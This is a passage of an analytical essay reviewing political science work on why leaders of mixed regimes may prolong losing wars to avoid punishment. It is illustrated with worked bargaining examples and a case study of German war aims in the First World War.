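These figures are calculated as if irregular removal were the only way out of office, so they overstate its risk in democracies, where an election usually removes the leader first. Combining them with the rates of punishment gives a rough estimate of leaders' fates by war outcome. If overthrown leaders of mixed regimes fare like overthrown leaders in general, a mixed-regime leader who seized power and then lost a war has about a 30 percent chance of exile, prison or death through irregular removal within the year, compared with 12 percent at peace. For a parliamentary leader who took office irregularly, the chance is about 7 percent after losing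 a war and 3 percent at peace.

Even leaders who are already in danger have something to lose from defeat. Goemans cites this as evidence against the assumption of truncated punishment, which holds that a leader's penalty cannot get much worse. He finds much less to deter such leaders from starting a lesser crisis. In a mixed regime, starting and losing a crisis raises the five-year risk only from 33 to 37 percent.

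### Whether defeat is the cause

Leaders choose most of their wars, which may distort these comparisons. If leaders avoid wars when defeat could lead to their overthrow, most defeats should involve leaders who could survive them, and the data would make defeat look safer than it is. Goemans replies that the results show the opposite pattern, since defeated leaders face a much higher risk of irregular removal. This is a good answer to the claim that selection hides the danger, but it does not establish how large the danger would be for a leader who has so far stayed out of war.

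Selection could also work the other way, because leaders who already expect a coup may be the ones who gamble on war, and some of them would have fallen without a defeat. Goemans acknowledges that the choice of war may depend on the risk of removal, but he argues that this would make the measured effect of defeat too small, because such leaders would pick the wars most likely to help them. But if they are desperate enough to start wars they are likely to lose, part of the eightfold increase reflects danger they already faced. Goemans did not estimate a model that could separate these possibilities. He says such a model would need at least three linked equations.

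The link between irregular removal and punishment raises a similar problem, because the comparison of 8 percent with 80 percent is a simple count that does not adjust for differences between countries. In Haiti, 64 percent of former leaders have been punished. Countries where soldiers often seize power may also be unsafe for former rulers however they leave. Goemans offers a direct reason for the link, that a successful coup leader wants to stop the old ruler from organizing a return. This is plausible, and it is hard to attribute all of such a large gap to national differences, but he did not test the explanation separately.

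Expected punishment can also determine how a leader leaves. A ruler with many enemies will not retire if that means prison, and so stays until forced out. The 92 percent who left by regular means and went unpunished include many who stepped down because they knew they would be safe, so a feared dictator who resigned could not count on the same odds.

Few leaders lost wars outright in these 85 years, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the eightfold increase runs from roughly fourfold to sixteenfold. The main model uses a single estimate of defeat's effect for all regime types, so the differences between rows in the table mostly reflect how dangerous each type is for leaders even without a defeat. When Goemans analyzed regime types separately, defeat in war still raised the risk of irregular removal for all of them.

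The more serious limitation for studying how wars end is that the data put all defeats in one category. A government that gives up a border district is coded as defeated, just like one whose capital falls. The results show that losing is dangerous for leaders, but not whether a leader who is already losing would be safer settling now or risking a worse defeat later.

### From a leader's fate to bargaining

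An earlier result from Chiozza and Goemans seemed to contradict the idea that frightened leaders fight. *Peace through Insecurity* (2003) jointly estimated the effects of crises on tenure and of tenure on crises, and found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. Separating regular removal from removal by force could reconcile this finding with the idea. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans again used a competing-risks model and argued that leaders who expect regular removal have little to gain from conflict and much to lose, while the reverse is true of leaders who expect removal by force.

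Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, formally model how the chance and consequences of losing office affect bargaining. In their model, leaders are more willing to make concessions if the result of a dispute has little effect on whether they stay in office, and if losing office is not very painful. They argue that both conditions hold more for democratic leaders than for others, which would help explain why democracies avoid war, especially with each other. They report that the model also predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime become involved in wars.

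In the example of states A and B, the two are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of all of it. If each dollar A obtains lowers its leader's chance of removal by 0.2 percentage points, and the leader regards removal as equivalent to losing $20, then a dollar for the country is worth $1.04 to the leader. For a dictator whose chance of removal falls by 0.8 points with each dollar, and who regards removal as equivalent to losing $250, a dollar for the country is worth $3.

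Both leaders count the full $20 cost of fighting, but it is much smaller relative to what the dictator has at stake. The democratic leader will accept about $31 for A, while the dictator insists on about $43. With two democratic leaders like this one, the range of splits both will accept is about $38 wide. With two such dictators, it is only $13 wide. The dictators can still reach a deal, but misjudging the odds of victory is more likely to prevent one. If each dictator overestimates the chance of victory by seven percentage points, no split satisfies both, while the democratic leaders could each overestimate it by 19 points and still agree.

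Selectorate theory, by contrast, holds that democratic leaders depend more than dictators on winning, because they cannot buy off as many supporters after a defeat. Goemans's results favor Debs and Goemans on this point, since defeat barely changes the risk of regular removal, the usual way for a democratic leader to lose office. But his category of regular removal may be too broad to settle the matter, because it includes both prime ministers who resign in disgrace after losing a war and those who retire when they choose. Licht (2022), in *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015*, objected that the leading data concentrate on violent exits and give an incomplete picture of how leaders gain and lose office. Her dataset on legal removals would allow a better test of whether defeat forces democratic leaders out early.

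## When fighting on is a rational gamble for the leader

Gambling for resurrection means continuing or escalating a losing war because only an unlikely recovery would save the leader. A leader is gambling in this sense when the country would choose to settle if it knew the odds and could decide for itself. If the enemy offers only annihilation, the country itself may prefer a slim chance of survival, so a leader who fights against the odds is not always gambling for resurrection.

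### From failing banks to losing wars

The phrase "gambling for resurrection" comes from banking, where economists used it for banks close to failure, such as the American savings and loan associations that took large risks in the 1980s. Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and owes its depositors 100. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the deposit insurer pays the missing 5. The owners could instead put all 95 into a venture that has a 20 percent chance of returning 150 and otherwise returns 50. This is a bad investment, since it returns only 70 on average. But the owners keep 50 if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails, because the law does not make them pay the bank's debts. The venture is therefore worth 10 to them, but it raises the insurer's expected bill from 5 to 40.

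Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied this idea to heads of state. In their model, the leader knows much more about a foreign conflict than voters do. Voters cannot tell whether a war was a good idea when it began, so they decide whether to keep the leader based on how it turned out.

This invented example illustrates the effect on the leader's incentives. Suppose office is worth 1 to any leader, and an adventurous leader also gets 0.5 from the glory of any war. An unwise war has a 30 percent chance of going well. If it goes badly, fighting on has a 10 percent chance of reversing that. If voters never removed leaders over wars, the adventurous leader would start this war, since it would be worth 1.5 and peace only 1. If voters remove anyone whose war fails, the adventurous leader has only a 37 percent chance of keeping office, even by fighting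 on when the war goes badly. The war is then worth 0.87, so the leader stays at peace.

Suppose a leader starts a war that has an 80 percent chance of going well, but it goes badly, and the chance of recovery falls to 10 percent. Voters would want to stop if they knew this, but they don't, and they will remove a leader who stops. The leader therefore fights on for the 10 percent chance. The voters' rule of removing leaders who stop kept the adventurer out of an unwise war, but it also prolongs this one.

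Voters could forgive leaders who end losing wars promptly, but then the adventurer could start an unwise war, abandon it if it went badly and keep office either way. In this example, voters could solve this by keeping leaders who stop early in office slightly more than one time in ten. Stopping would then be better for the leader than fighting on, and starting an unwise war would still be worse than peace. But to set that rate, voters would have to know the chance of recovery, and the problem arises because they don't.

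Downs and Rocke describe other drawbacks of judging leaders by results. Voters sometimes remove a capable leader who made the best possible decision but was unlucky. Judging by results may also make leaders too timid. In the example, a leader who doesn't care about glory would avoid even the war with good odds, because it carries an 18 percent chance of losing office and peace carries none. Downs and Rocke therefore look for ways to deter excessive caution as well as aggression.

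### Three leaders in the same war

Some leaders who would lose office after a settlement have no reason to gamble. Suppose a country is losing a war and can settle now at a loss of 20. Fighting on has a 25 percent chance of reducing the loss to 10 and a 75 percent chance of raising it to 70. The expected loss from fighting on is therefore 55, so the country should settle.

The settlement would be a moderate loss, meaning a defeat on limited terms. Losing 70 would be a disastrous loss, meaning collapse, occupation or very heavy terms. Three possible leaders all value staying in power at 1, safe retirement at 0.6 and punishment at 0. Each would stay in power after a recovery and be punished after a disastrous loss. They differ only in what would happen to them after a settlement.

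| Leader | What a settlement brings | Value of settling | Value of fighting on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 10% chance of staying in power, otherwise punishment | 0.1 | 0.25 | Fights on |
| B | Safe retirement | 0.6 | 0.25 | Settles |
| C | An 80% chance of staying in power | At least 0.8 | 0.25 | Settles |

The country is better off fighting on only if the chance of recovery is above 83 percent. Leader A will fight on at anything above 10 percent, so A and the country disagree whenever the chance is between 10 and 83 percent. B will fight on above 60 percent. C's threshold is 80 percent or more, close to the country's.

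B settles only because safe retirement is worth something to B. If B cared only about office, settling would be worth 0, and B would gamble as A does. Downs and Rocke's leader gambles because stopping means removal from office. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, distinguishes losing office from being punished afterward, and expects mixed regimes to produce leaders in A's position. The two accounts therefore differ on what a leader will do if a settlement means losing office but retiring safely. In the example, such a leader settles if safe retirement is worth more than a quarter as much as power.

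### What the gamble depends on

Leader A's decision rests on several assumptions, and changing any of them can reverse it.

One is truncated punishment, where a greater defeat leaves the leader little worse off than a smaller one. It works like the protection bank owners have from the bank's debts. If a moderate loss meant a tolerable exile for A and a disastrous loss still meant death, A would settle if exile were worth more than about a sixth as much as power. In Goemans's records, leaders who fell to force met fates ranging from exile to violent death, so a worse defeat could probably have left many of them worse off. Truncation is plausible for a ruler whose enemies will kill him after any defeat, but not for overthrown leaders in general.

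The calculation also leaves out the country's losses. Fighting on raises those losses by 35 on average and A's chance of staying in power by 15 percentage points. A leader who cared more about avoiding the extra losses than about the extra chance would settle, however severe the personal penalty.

The leader also needs a course of action that offers some chance of recovery. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) describe two ways to create one in wartime. A commander can take troops from one part of the front and mass them for a breakthrough elsewhere, which also makes an enemy breakthrough more likely. Or the leader can try something new, such as an untested weapon. They admit that real leaders cannot choose any gamble they like. An army that has run out of fuel may have no plan with even a one in ten chance of success, and then even A has no reason to continue.

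The leader must also control the decision. Officers may refuse to attack or may depose the leader, as Salamanca's generals did in Bolivia. If a cabinet has to approve the next offensive and its members expect to retire safely, a frightened prime minister may not get their consent. If the leader would be safe after a settlement but the generals would not, the generals may block the settlement.

Finally, fighting on is a rational gamble only if nobody can make the leader a binding promise of mercy. Voters might gain by promising in advance to keep a leader who accepts a bad settlement, but Goemans and Fey point out that the promise would not be credible, because voters would have no reason to honor it after the settlement.

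A promise of safety is easier to believe than a promise of office. If courts and laws protect former leaders, voters can remove B and B will be safe without depending on anyone's mercy. An offer of refuge abroad might give A the same safety.

Leaders may also avoid punishment by shifting the blame. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) argue that a leader who replaces the foreign minister can then concede defeat and be punished less for it. They found that such replacements shorten interstate wars that end in defeat. This supports the idea that leaders have alternatives to fighting on, but the study did not test whether leaders who replaced their foreign minister were in fact punished less. A leader may also replace the minister after deciding to make peace, in which case the replacement reflects that decision rather than causing it. Some leaders find blame harder to avoid, and Prorok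 (2013) argues that in civil wars the leaders whom people hold responsible for the war are the ones with reason to gamble.

### Gambles that institutions induce

Downs and Rocke's explanation requires voters to be ignorant. In Goemans and Fey's model, everyone has full information, including the likely result of the war, and leaders still gamble.

Each member of the selectorate is more likely to support the leader if the war ends well, and the leader stays in office if more than half of them do. Suppose there are 200 members, who decide independently. If the result of the war makes each member 45 percent likely to support the leader, the leader has about an 8 percent chance of staying in office. If each is 55 percent likely, the leader's chance is about 92 percent. A small increase in each member's likelihood of support therefore improves the leader's chance much more when that likelihood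 is near 50 percent than when it is near 0 or 100 percent, where the increase makes almost no difference.

The leader's chance of staying in office rises along an S-shaped curve as each member of the selectorate becomes more likely to support the leader. Goemans and Fey approximate this curve as Φ(√*n*(*s* − ½)), where *n* is the size of the selectorate, *s* is each member's chance of supporting the leader, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their formula makes the curve about half as steep in the middle as it should be, because the standard deviation of the number of supporters there is √*n*/2, not √*n*. This error does not change the S-shape, on which the argument depends.

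Suppose a leader can end the war now with each member 45 percent likely to be supportive, or launch a new offensive that is equally likely to raise this to 55 percent or lower it to 35 percent. The offensive would leave average support unchanged but raise the leader's chance of keeping office from 8 percent to about 46 percent. A leader who is already at 55 percent should avoid a gamble of the same size, because it would cut the chance of keeping office from 92 percent to about 54 percent. The need for majority support makes the first leader seek risk and the second avoid it, though neither likes or dislikes risk by temperament.

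This partly answers Fearon's doubt that many leaders enjoy gambling on war. He meant people who would welcome risk in any situation, whereas Goemans and Fey's leaders welcome it only when they are losing.

The winning side might prevent the gamble by offering better terms than the fighting justifies. Suppose the winner expects to get 80 percent of what is in dispute and the loser expects 20 percent, and the winner's leader needs at least 50 percent to stay in office. Suppose also that the selectorates are so large that each leader is almost certain to survive with the necessary share and to fall with less.

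If the losing leader needs 67 percent to survive, the best gamble gives a 30 percent chance of getting that much and a 70 percent chance of getting nothing. To prevent it, the winning side would have to offer nearly 67 percent, and then its own leader would fall. Letting the loser gamble leaves the winning leader with a 70 percent chance of survival, so the war continues.

If the losing leader needs only 40 percent, the winner can offer about that much and keep 60 percent. Both leaders are then safe or nearly safe, and the war ends. In this simplified version, a winner who can make an offer will make one if the shares the two leaders need add up to less than the whole.

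As in Powell's model of rival factions, the commitment problem is inside the losing country. The result also depends on who can make an offer. In Goemans and Fey's model, only one country can, and if that country is losing, its leader always gambles. The winner might prefer to offer the leader enough to stop fighting, but it cannot make an offer. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold under more realistic bargaining, but they did not model it.

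The test case is the decision by Germany's leaders on January 9, 1917, to let submarines sink ships without restriction. In December 1916, President Wilson had asked the countries at war for their peace terms. David Lloyd George, the new British prime minister, had demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees," including the removal of Prussia's military caste. On April 2, 1917, Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany.

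Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's leaders needed more from the war than Britain's did. The German elite was unwilling to share power with the working class and hoped to reward it with land and reparations instead. Many in the elite feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could offer political reform, and in 1918 Parliament more than doubled the number of people who could vote.

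German leaders were also pessimistic about the war and knew the risks of unrestricted submarine warfare. Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war went on. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had called the submarine campaign an all-or-nothing gamble. The day before the decision, Hindenburg told the other commanders that they expected war with America.

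Fearon's and Powell's explanations fit the case less well. Germany had already begun such campaigns in February 1915 and March 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little about Germany's resolve from a third. If German leaders had mainly feared that Britain would break a peace treaty, they should have insisted on territory that was easy to defend. But they were willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, although this would have made Germany harder to defend.

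The case is persuasive about what German leaders feared, but it is less clear that they sacrificed the country's interests. Britain's terms would have been very harmful to Germany as well as to its ruling class. Goemans and Fey contend that the campaign made extreme results more likely without improving the expected one, but nobody at the time calculated the expected result. Some of the evidence comes from memoirs that Ludendorff and Bethmann Hollweg published after the defeat, when both had reason to say they had no choice. Goemans and Fey chose the case because a gamble seemed to have been decisive, and they acknowledge that one case cannot replace a test on many wars.

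### Commanders who gamble with battles

A similar problem arises between a ruler and the generals. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone 2009) models a general who receives a signal about whether conditions favor an attack. The signal is always correct if the general is competent and no better than a guess if he is not. The ruler cannot see the signal and does not know whether the general is competent. If the general attacks, the ruler learns something from the result and then decides whether to replace him.

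The ruler always wants the general who seems more likely to be competent, and cannot promise to keep one who seems less so. If dismissal means a comfortable retirement, a patriotic general can follow the signal and accept the consequences, but if it means prison or death, his choice depends on how he compares with his likely replacement.

A general who fears losing his command may be too timid or too reckless, depending on how much the ruler trusts him. If the ruler trusts him more than anyone who might replace him, he keeps his command by defending, because the ruler then learns nothing new about him. Even an attack with a 70 percent chance of success may be too dangerous for him. If the ruler has more confidence in the replacement, the general will lose his command if he defends. He may then order an attack that he expects to fail, because a 20 percent chance of success is better than none.

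Kedziora and Stone use this to explain why an autocracy's war effort can collapse after its first serious defeats. A defeat lowers the ruler's opinion of the generals, who then need a quick victory to save themselves. They attack in poor conditions and lose again, which makes their position worse.

Their main illustration contrasts Hitler's treatment of his generals with Churchill's. Hitler imprisoned General von Sponeck after a failure in Crimea and had him executed in 1944. He dismissed others who asked to withdraw from exposed positions. Churchill constantly pressed Archibald Wavell, his commander in the Middle East, to attack, and dismissed him in 1941 after an offensive in the Libyan desert failed. But Wavell could delay and object without fearing for his life.

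The examples fit the model only loosely. Most of the German generals in Kedziora and Stone's account wanted to retreat, but Hitler forbade it. Their armies took reckless risks on his orders, not because frightened generals chose to attack. Dismissal was not always dangerous. Hitler removed Gerd von Rundstedt from command in 1941, but by 1944 Rundstedt was Erwin Rommel's superior in France. Wavell launched the offensive even though he had warned that his tanks were in poor condition, so the safety of a democratic general did not prevent a bad attack. Kedziora and Stone themselves call Rommel a striking counterexample, since he took enormous risks in Africa while Hitler still thought highly of him.

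### Other reasons for fighting on

Leaders may continue a losing war without gambling for resurrection, and several other explanations predict much the same behavior.

A diversionary war is one that a leader starts or escalates to win support at home. The idea overlaps with gambling for resurrection, and Goemans and Fey call their model one of diversionary war, although they apply it to a war already under way. The two differ in the source of the danger to the leader. A president who faces a failing economy and starts a border war is creating a diversion. A president who was popular until a war went badly, and who continues it for fear of the consequences of losing, is gambling for resurrection. Evidence of when the domestic threat began and what the leader's opponents were complaining about can help distinguish them.

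The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it. Biggs (2026), in *Military Stalemate and the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, gives the example of an investor whose $100,000 in shares has fallen to $75,000. The lost $25,000 should not affect what the investor does next, but people often take further risks to recover such losses. In war, the losses include lives, and Biggs cites research in which information about casualties increased support for continuing.

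For a leader gambling for resurrection, past deaths matter only if they make punishment more likely or affect the chance of victory. A change of leader does little to distinguish this gamble from the sunk cost fallacy, because both explanations predict that a successor, who did not make the original decision, will be more willing to settle. Biggs notes that people are more prone to the fallacy when they feel responsible for the earlier investment. Leaders who started a war and could retire safely after losing it would provide a better test. If they still fight on in hopeless conditions, sunk costs are a better explanation than fear of punishment.

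The public's mistake can also make it rational for a leader to gamble on further fighting. People who cannot bear to think their soldiers died for nothing may punish a leader who settles.

Another explanation comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. In this account, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to take risks to avoid losses. Biggs describes a well-known experiment in which people chose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone. Nearly three-quarters chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same options by the number who would die, more than three-quarters chose the risky one.

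In this theory, people facing losses are willing to gamble mainly because each additional loss hurts less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. Loss aversion, another part of the theory, is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. By itself, it makes people more cautious about a bet they could win or lose.

Diminishing sensitivity would have to be extreme to explain Leader A's choice if A were judging only the country's losses. If A took the probabilities at face value, a loss of 70 would have to feel less than a third worse than a loss of 20, even if a loss of 10 did not hurt at all. Prospect theory can more easily explain gambles that are only slightly worse than settling. Nor does it explain why A would gamble when B and C would not, if all three see the country's losses the same way. Evidence for gambling for resurrection would be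 that leaders' choices change with their personal prospects while the military situation stays the same, whereas prospect theory is the better explanation if their choices change with how advisers describe the options.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the leader is sincerely optimistic. A leader who believed the chance of recovery was 90 percent would fight on for the country's sake, since a chance of 83 percent is enough to justify it. Public statements don't help much, because a leader with no hope of victory will also claim to be confident. Diaries, minutes and private letters are better evidence, especially if they were written before the result was known. An optimist should also become more willing to settle as bad news arrives, and should turn down an offer of personal safety that requires accepting a bad peace. A leader like A will ignore bad news until there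 is almost no chance of recovery, but should take the offer.

A government may contain both optimists and gamblers. In January 1917, the German navy promised that its submarines could force Britain to negotiate before American help arrived. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong. They asked in reply where he thought it would be by autumn without using the submarines. He gave up his opposition, although he believed that failure would bring the worst possible end. Three weeks earlier, a member of the Reichstag had written in his diary that the chancellor would soon lose office unless he yielded.

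## Which regimes prolong losing wars

A leader who expects punishment after even a moderate loss has the strongest reason to gamble. To test that idea, researchers need to identify such leaders before seeing what they do. Goemans identifies them by regime type in both *Fighting for Survival* (2000) and the book *War and Punishment* (2000).

He distinguishes three fates for a leader after a war: staying in power, only losing power, or losing power and also being exiled, imprisoned or killed. The table gives the fates he expects for leaders of three kinds of regime.

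| Regime | After a moderate loss | After a disastrous loss | Leader's choice when losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Loses power but is safe | Loses power and may also face punishment | Settles |
| Dictatorship | Probably stays in power | Loses power and faces punishment | Settles |
| Mixed regime | Loses power and faces punishment | Loses power and faces punishment | Fights on |

A dictator who accepts a moderate loss still has the police and soldiers who suppress opponents, but may lose them by fighting until the army collapses. Voters may remove a democratic leader who settles, but the law protects that leader afterward. The leader of a mixed regime has neither protection, because the regime is not repressive enough to silence its opponents after a defeat, and it excludes many people from power, so opponents may have to overthrow its leaders to replace them. In the earlier example,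 Leader A corresponds to the leader of a mixed regime, B to the democratic leader, and C to the dictator.

Selectorate theory expects democratic leaders to try harder when a war is going badly, whereas Goemans expects them to get out quickly.

His theory also explains why a leader might demand more as a war gets worse. A mixed regime may survive if the war brings large enough gains to compensate the population for its suffering. As more soldiers die, the regime needs larger gains, even if the army is less likely to win them.

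Suppose two countries are dividing $100, and further fighting would cost each of them $10. After a year of war, each expects to win half by fighting on. The first country should accept anything above $40, and its enemy would let it have up to $60. If the first country's leader needs $45 to survive, the two sides can make a deal. Two years later, the first country expects to win only $30 by fighting on, so it should accept anything above $20, and the enemy would let it have up to $40. But if the leader now needs $65 to make up for the deaths, the leader and the enemy can't agree on a deal, even though the bargaining range between the two countries is still $20 wide.

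If private information were the only obstacle to peace, bad news should make a government lower its demands. Demands that rise after bad news would therefore be better evidence for Goemans's theory than a refusal to surrender, which has many possible explanations.

### Evidence from many wars

Goemans found that wars in which a mixed regime is losing last longer than other wars and kill more soldiers on both sides. These results are not fully independent, since a longer war at the same intensity kills more people. The second result still matters because it means that the losing leader's gamble also harms the winning country.

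Domestic politics probably has less influence on how long wars last than the factors realists emphasize, such as military power. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, cites a study by Bennett and Stam that found domestic politics important but secondary to these factors.

Few wars are available for testing the theory. By Weisiger's count, the median war between states lasted about four months. The 10 percent of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 percent of the battle deaths of the past two centuries. In a sample of 80 wars, that would be only eight. The average number of deaths for any type of regime therefore depends heavily on how a researcher classifies a few countries, above all Germany in 1914.

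Germany's classification is open to dispute. German men elected the national parliament, the Reichstag, but the chancellor answered to Kaiser Wilhelm II. An unequal voting system limited workers' influence in Prussia, the largest state. This looks like a mixed regime, but by 1917 the army's high command had so much power that some historians describe the regime as a military dictatorship. If they are right, Goemans's theory predicts that Germany would have accepted a moderate loss. Britain is also hard to classify, since before 1918 no women and only about 60 percent of men could vote in national elections. Goemans can reply that British ministers who lost power had no reason to fear prison, whatever the size of the electorate.

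It is also hard to decide which wars a mixed regime was losing. A researcher who identifies losers by the final result will count a mixed regime whose gamble succeeded as a winner, and will include losers whose leaders were never offered moderate terms. The theory is about leaders who know they are losing and could still settle, and it is difficult to identify them without reading what they wrote at the time.

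Later research has mostly tested related claims rather than repeating Goemans's comparison. Debs and Goemans tested which regimes become involved in wars, not how long they keep fighting wars they are losing, and Quiroz Flores and colleagues studied the replacement of foreign ministers. Goemans's later data on removals suggest that mixed regimes differ from others only in degree.

Democracies may also prolong losing wars, contrary to the prediction that they withdraw quickly. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) examines why democracies seem less likely to win long wars. One possibility is that some wars become long because a losing democracy is slow to surrender, since voters punish leaders who abandon a commitment too soon.

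### Germany from the Marne to the submarine campaign

*War and Punishment* tests the theory in detail on Germany, Russia, France and Britain during the First World War. Germany is the most important case because its leaders continued a costly war for years and kept demanding large gains.

Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg drew up a list of war aims on September 9, 1914, when German armies seemed close to defeating France at the Battle of the Marne. 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017) describes this September Program as a loose collection of demands from different groups. The program would have made Belgium a kind of vassal state and France economically dependent on Germany. It also called for a German-led customs union in Europe and an empire in central Africa.

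The German armies soon had to retreat. Erich von Falkenhayn, who became the army's chief of staff that month, wanted to tell the public how serious the situation was, but Bethmann refused because he thought the population would not accept a peace without a reward after so many deaths. WBUR's *Lost History* (2012) quotes a letter in which Bethmann told the Kaiser that the German people needed a peace that would "recompense it in full for the enormous sacrifices" they had made. Goemans attributes almost exactly this reasoning to leaders of mixed regimes.

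In private, however, Bethmann began to pursue much smaller aims. He concealed this from the annexationists, who wanted large territorial gains, while assuring the Social Democrats that the war was defensive. The annexationists included major business associations and the Pan-German League, a radical nationalist group that publicly called him a slacker. In June 1915, 1,347 public figures signed a petition for extensive conquests. A rival petition for a negotiated peace attracted less support, and even its signatories did not rule out annexations.

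Germany's prospects worsened in 1916. By July, Falkenhayn doubted that the army was strong enough to defeat Russia and also win in the west. He resigned in August after the failure at Verdun, and Hindenburg and Ludendorff took command. Terraine (1987), in *Germany 1917*, gives German casualties for 1916 as at least 1.4 million and quotes Ludendorff's later description of the army as "utterly worn out." As the war became more desperate, the annexationist groups asked for even more territory.

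The German government sent a peace note in December 1916, but the terms it had in mind included influence over Belgium and possession of the French iron-ore field at Longwy-Briey. The Allies were almost certain to refuse. According to 1914-1918-online's *Peace Initiatives*, Bethmann thought a refusal might strengthen opposition to the war in France and Russia and persuade one of them to make a separate peace. The refusal also gave Germany a pretext for unrestricted submarine warfare, the gamble that Goemans and Fey chose as their test case.

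### Germany's aims in 1917 and 1918

*The failure of peace by negotiation in 1917* (Stevenson, 1991) describes a meeting in March 1917 between Bethmann and Count Czernin, the foreign minister of Austria-Hungary, who said his country was at the end of its strength. They agreed that the least they could accept was a return to the prewar borders. If the war went better, Germany would expand in Poland and the Baltic, and Austria-Hungary in Romania. Bethmann seemed resigned to losing some colonies and to controlling Belgium mainly through a railway and customs union.

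Just after the Russian Revolution forced the tsar to abdicate, Hindenburg argued that peace was now closer and that Germany should define its aims. Wilhelm overruled Bethmann's objections, and military and civilian leaders met at Kreuznach on April 23. They agreed to annex Lithuania, Courland on the Baltic coast, much of Poland, Luxembourg and Longwy-Briey. German troops would occupy Belgium, and Germany would keep Liège and the Flanders coast permanently or on a 99-year lease. Bethmann called these aims fantasies that would matter only if Germany could dictate the peace. He intended to keep seeking a separate peace with one of the Allies.

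On April 12, Czernin tried to frighten the German leaders into moderation by sending them a memorandum that predicted revolution in both empires if they fought through another winter. Wilhelm doubted that Germans would revolt. Bethmann replied that submitting to the enemy was the most likely way to bring down the monarchies. Bethmann's reply supports Goemans's claim that German leaders saw a bad peace as more dangerous than further fighting. Wilhelm's response is harder to interpret, because a ruler who does not expect a revolution has less need to gamble to prevent one.

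In July, a majority of the Reichstag passed a resolution for a peace without forced annexations, but the high command rejected it. By then it was becoming clear that the submarines could not starve Britain before American forces arrived. That autumn, the civilian leaders and probably the Kaiser were willing to consider restoring Belgium and returning to the prewar borders in the west, perhaps with concessions in Alsace-Lorraine, if Germany could expand at Russia's expense. French and British leaders did not follow up the secret contacts that might have tested this offer.

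Russia formally left the war in March 1918 with the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which gave Germany control of large parts of the former Russian empire. German strategists now imagined dominating the continent from the Bay of Biscay to the Urals, and the army launched a major offensive in the west.

The German government made its largest demands when its prospects seemed to be improving, in September 1914, April 1917 and early 1918, and the civilian leaders' private aims shrank when the war went badly. The claim that Germany's aims grew as its prospects worsened is therefore only partly right, though it does describe the annexationists in 1916. Goemans's theory does better at explaining why Bethmann would not admit in public that the civilian leaders' aims had shrunk. He feared what people would do if they learned that their sacrifices would bring no reward.

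Much of the evidence for 1917 comes from documents written at the time, such as the minutes of the German-Austrian conferences and the letters between Hindenburg and Bethmann that Stevenson uses. André Scherer and Jacques Grunewald published these in a four-volume collection between 1966 and 1978. The documents are a more reliable guide than Ludendorff's memoirs to what the commanders believed, and they make the high command look more optimistic. In April 1917, Hindenburg and Ludendorff pressed for total victory. This is hard to reconcile with Ludendorff's later claim that defeat had seemed inevitable without the submarines, unless the tsar's fall had quickly restored their confidence.

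The same documents leave doubt about whose fate mattered. Bethmann lost office in July 1917 and retired safely. After the defeat, Wilhelm went into exile in the Netherlands, but Hindenburg remained in command of the army and later became president. In his reply to Czernin, Bethmann wrote about the survival of the monarchy and did not mention prison or death for himself. Goemans's argument fits Germany best if "leader" means a ruling elite that feared losing its position, a looser claim than the one in the table of fates.

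### Russia, Austria-Hungary, France and Britain

Tsarist Russia, the other mixed regime in the book's case studies, also kept fighting after severe defeats. In 1915, it lost Poland, Lithuania and Courland but did not make a separate peace. Nicholas II lost his throne in March 1917, and the Bolsheviks shot him in July 1918. His fate shows what a leader of a mixed regime had to fear, but the revolution came while Russia was still at war. A leader who keeps fighting to avoid punishment after a settlement may provoke a revolt by doing so.

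The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917, agreed to an armistice in December and then accepted the terms of Brest-Litovsk. They gave up an enormous amount of territory but remained in power, as Goemans would expect of a dictatorship that can suppress its opponents. But they had opposed the war from the start, so their case does not show whether a dictatorship responsible for starting the war would have settled as readily.

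Austria-Hungary is a harder case for the theory. It too was between democracy and dictatorship, and its leaders feared revolution as much as Germany's did, but they tried to get out of the war. In March 1917, the new emperor, Karl, sent a secret letter to the French through his brother-in-law, Prince Sixte of Bourbon. He promised to support France's "just claims" to Alsace-Lorraine and favored restoring Belgium and Serbia. The talks failed mainly because Italy wanted Austrian territory that Karl would not give up, and because neither side would abandon its allies. Karl and Czernin did not want peace at any price, since they still hoped for gains if the war improved. But they thought another winter of war would destroy their monarchy, while Bethmann thought submission would destroy Germany's, so having a mixed regime did not determine which danger leaders feared more.

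France and Britain present the opposite difficulty, because they were democracies that refused to settle. France kept fighting after a failed offensive in the spring of 1917 set off mutinies from which its army took months to recover. British policy in February 1917 was to refuse any contact with Germany about peace. Large territorial ambitions were not limited to mixed regimes either. WBUR reports that after the victory on the Marne, France agreed to support Russian claims to the Turkish Straits and part of eastern Poland. In return, Russia would support France in recovering Alsace-Lorraine and annexing as much German land on the Rhine as it wanted.

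The best defense of Goemans's prediction is that France and Britain were not losing. They could expect American help, so their leaders did not have to choose between a moderate loss and a gamble. Stevenson's account supports this, but it also applies to Germany, since he judges that neither side had reason to give up hope of victory before July or August 1918. If he is right, the belief that they could win may have been enough to keep German leaders fighting for much of the war, even without fear of punishment.

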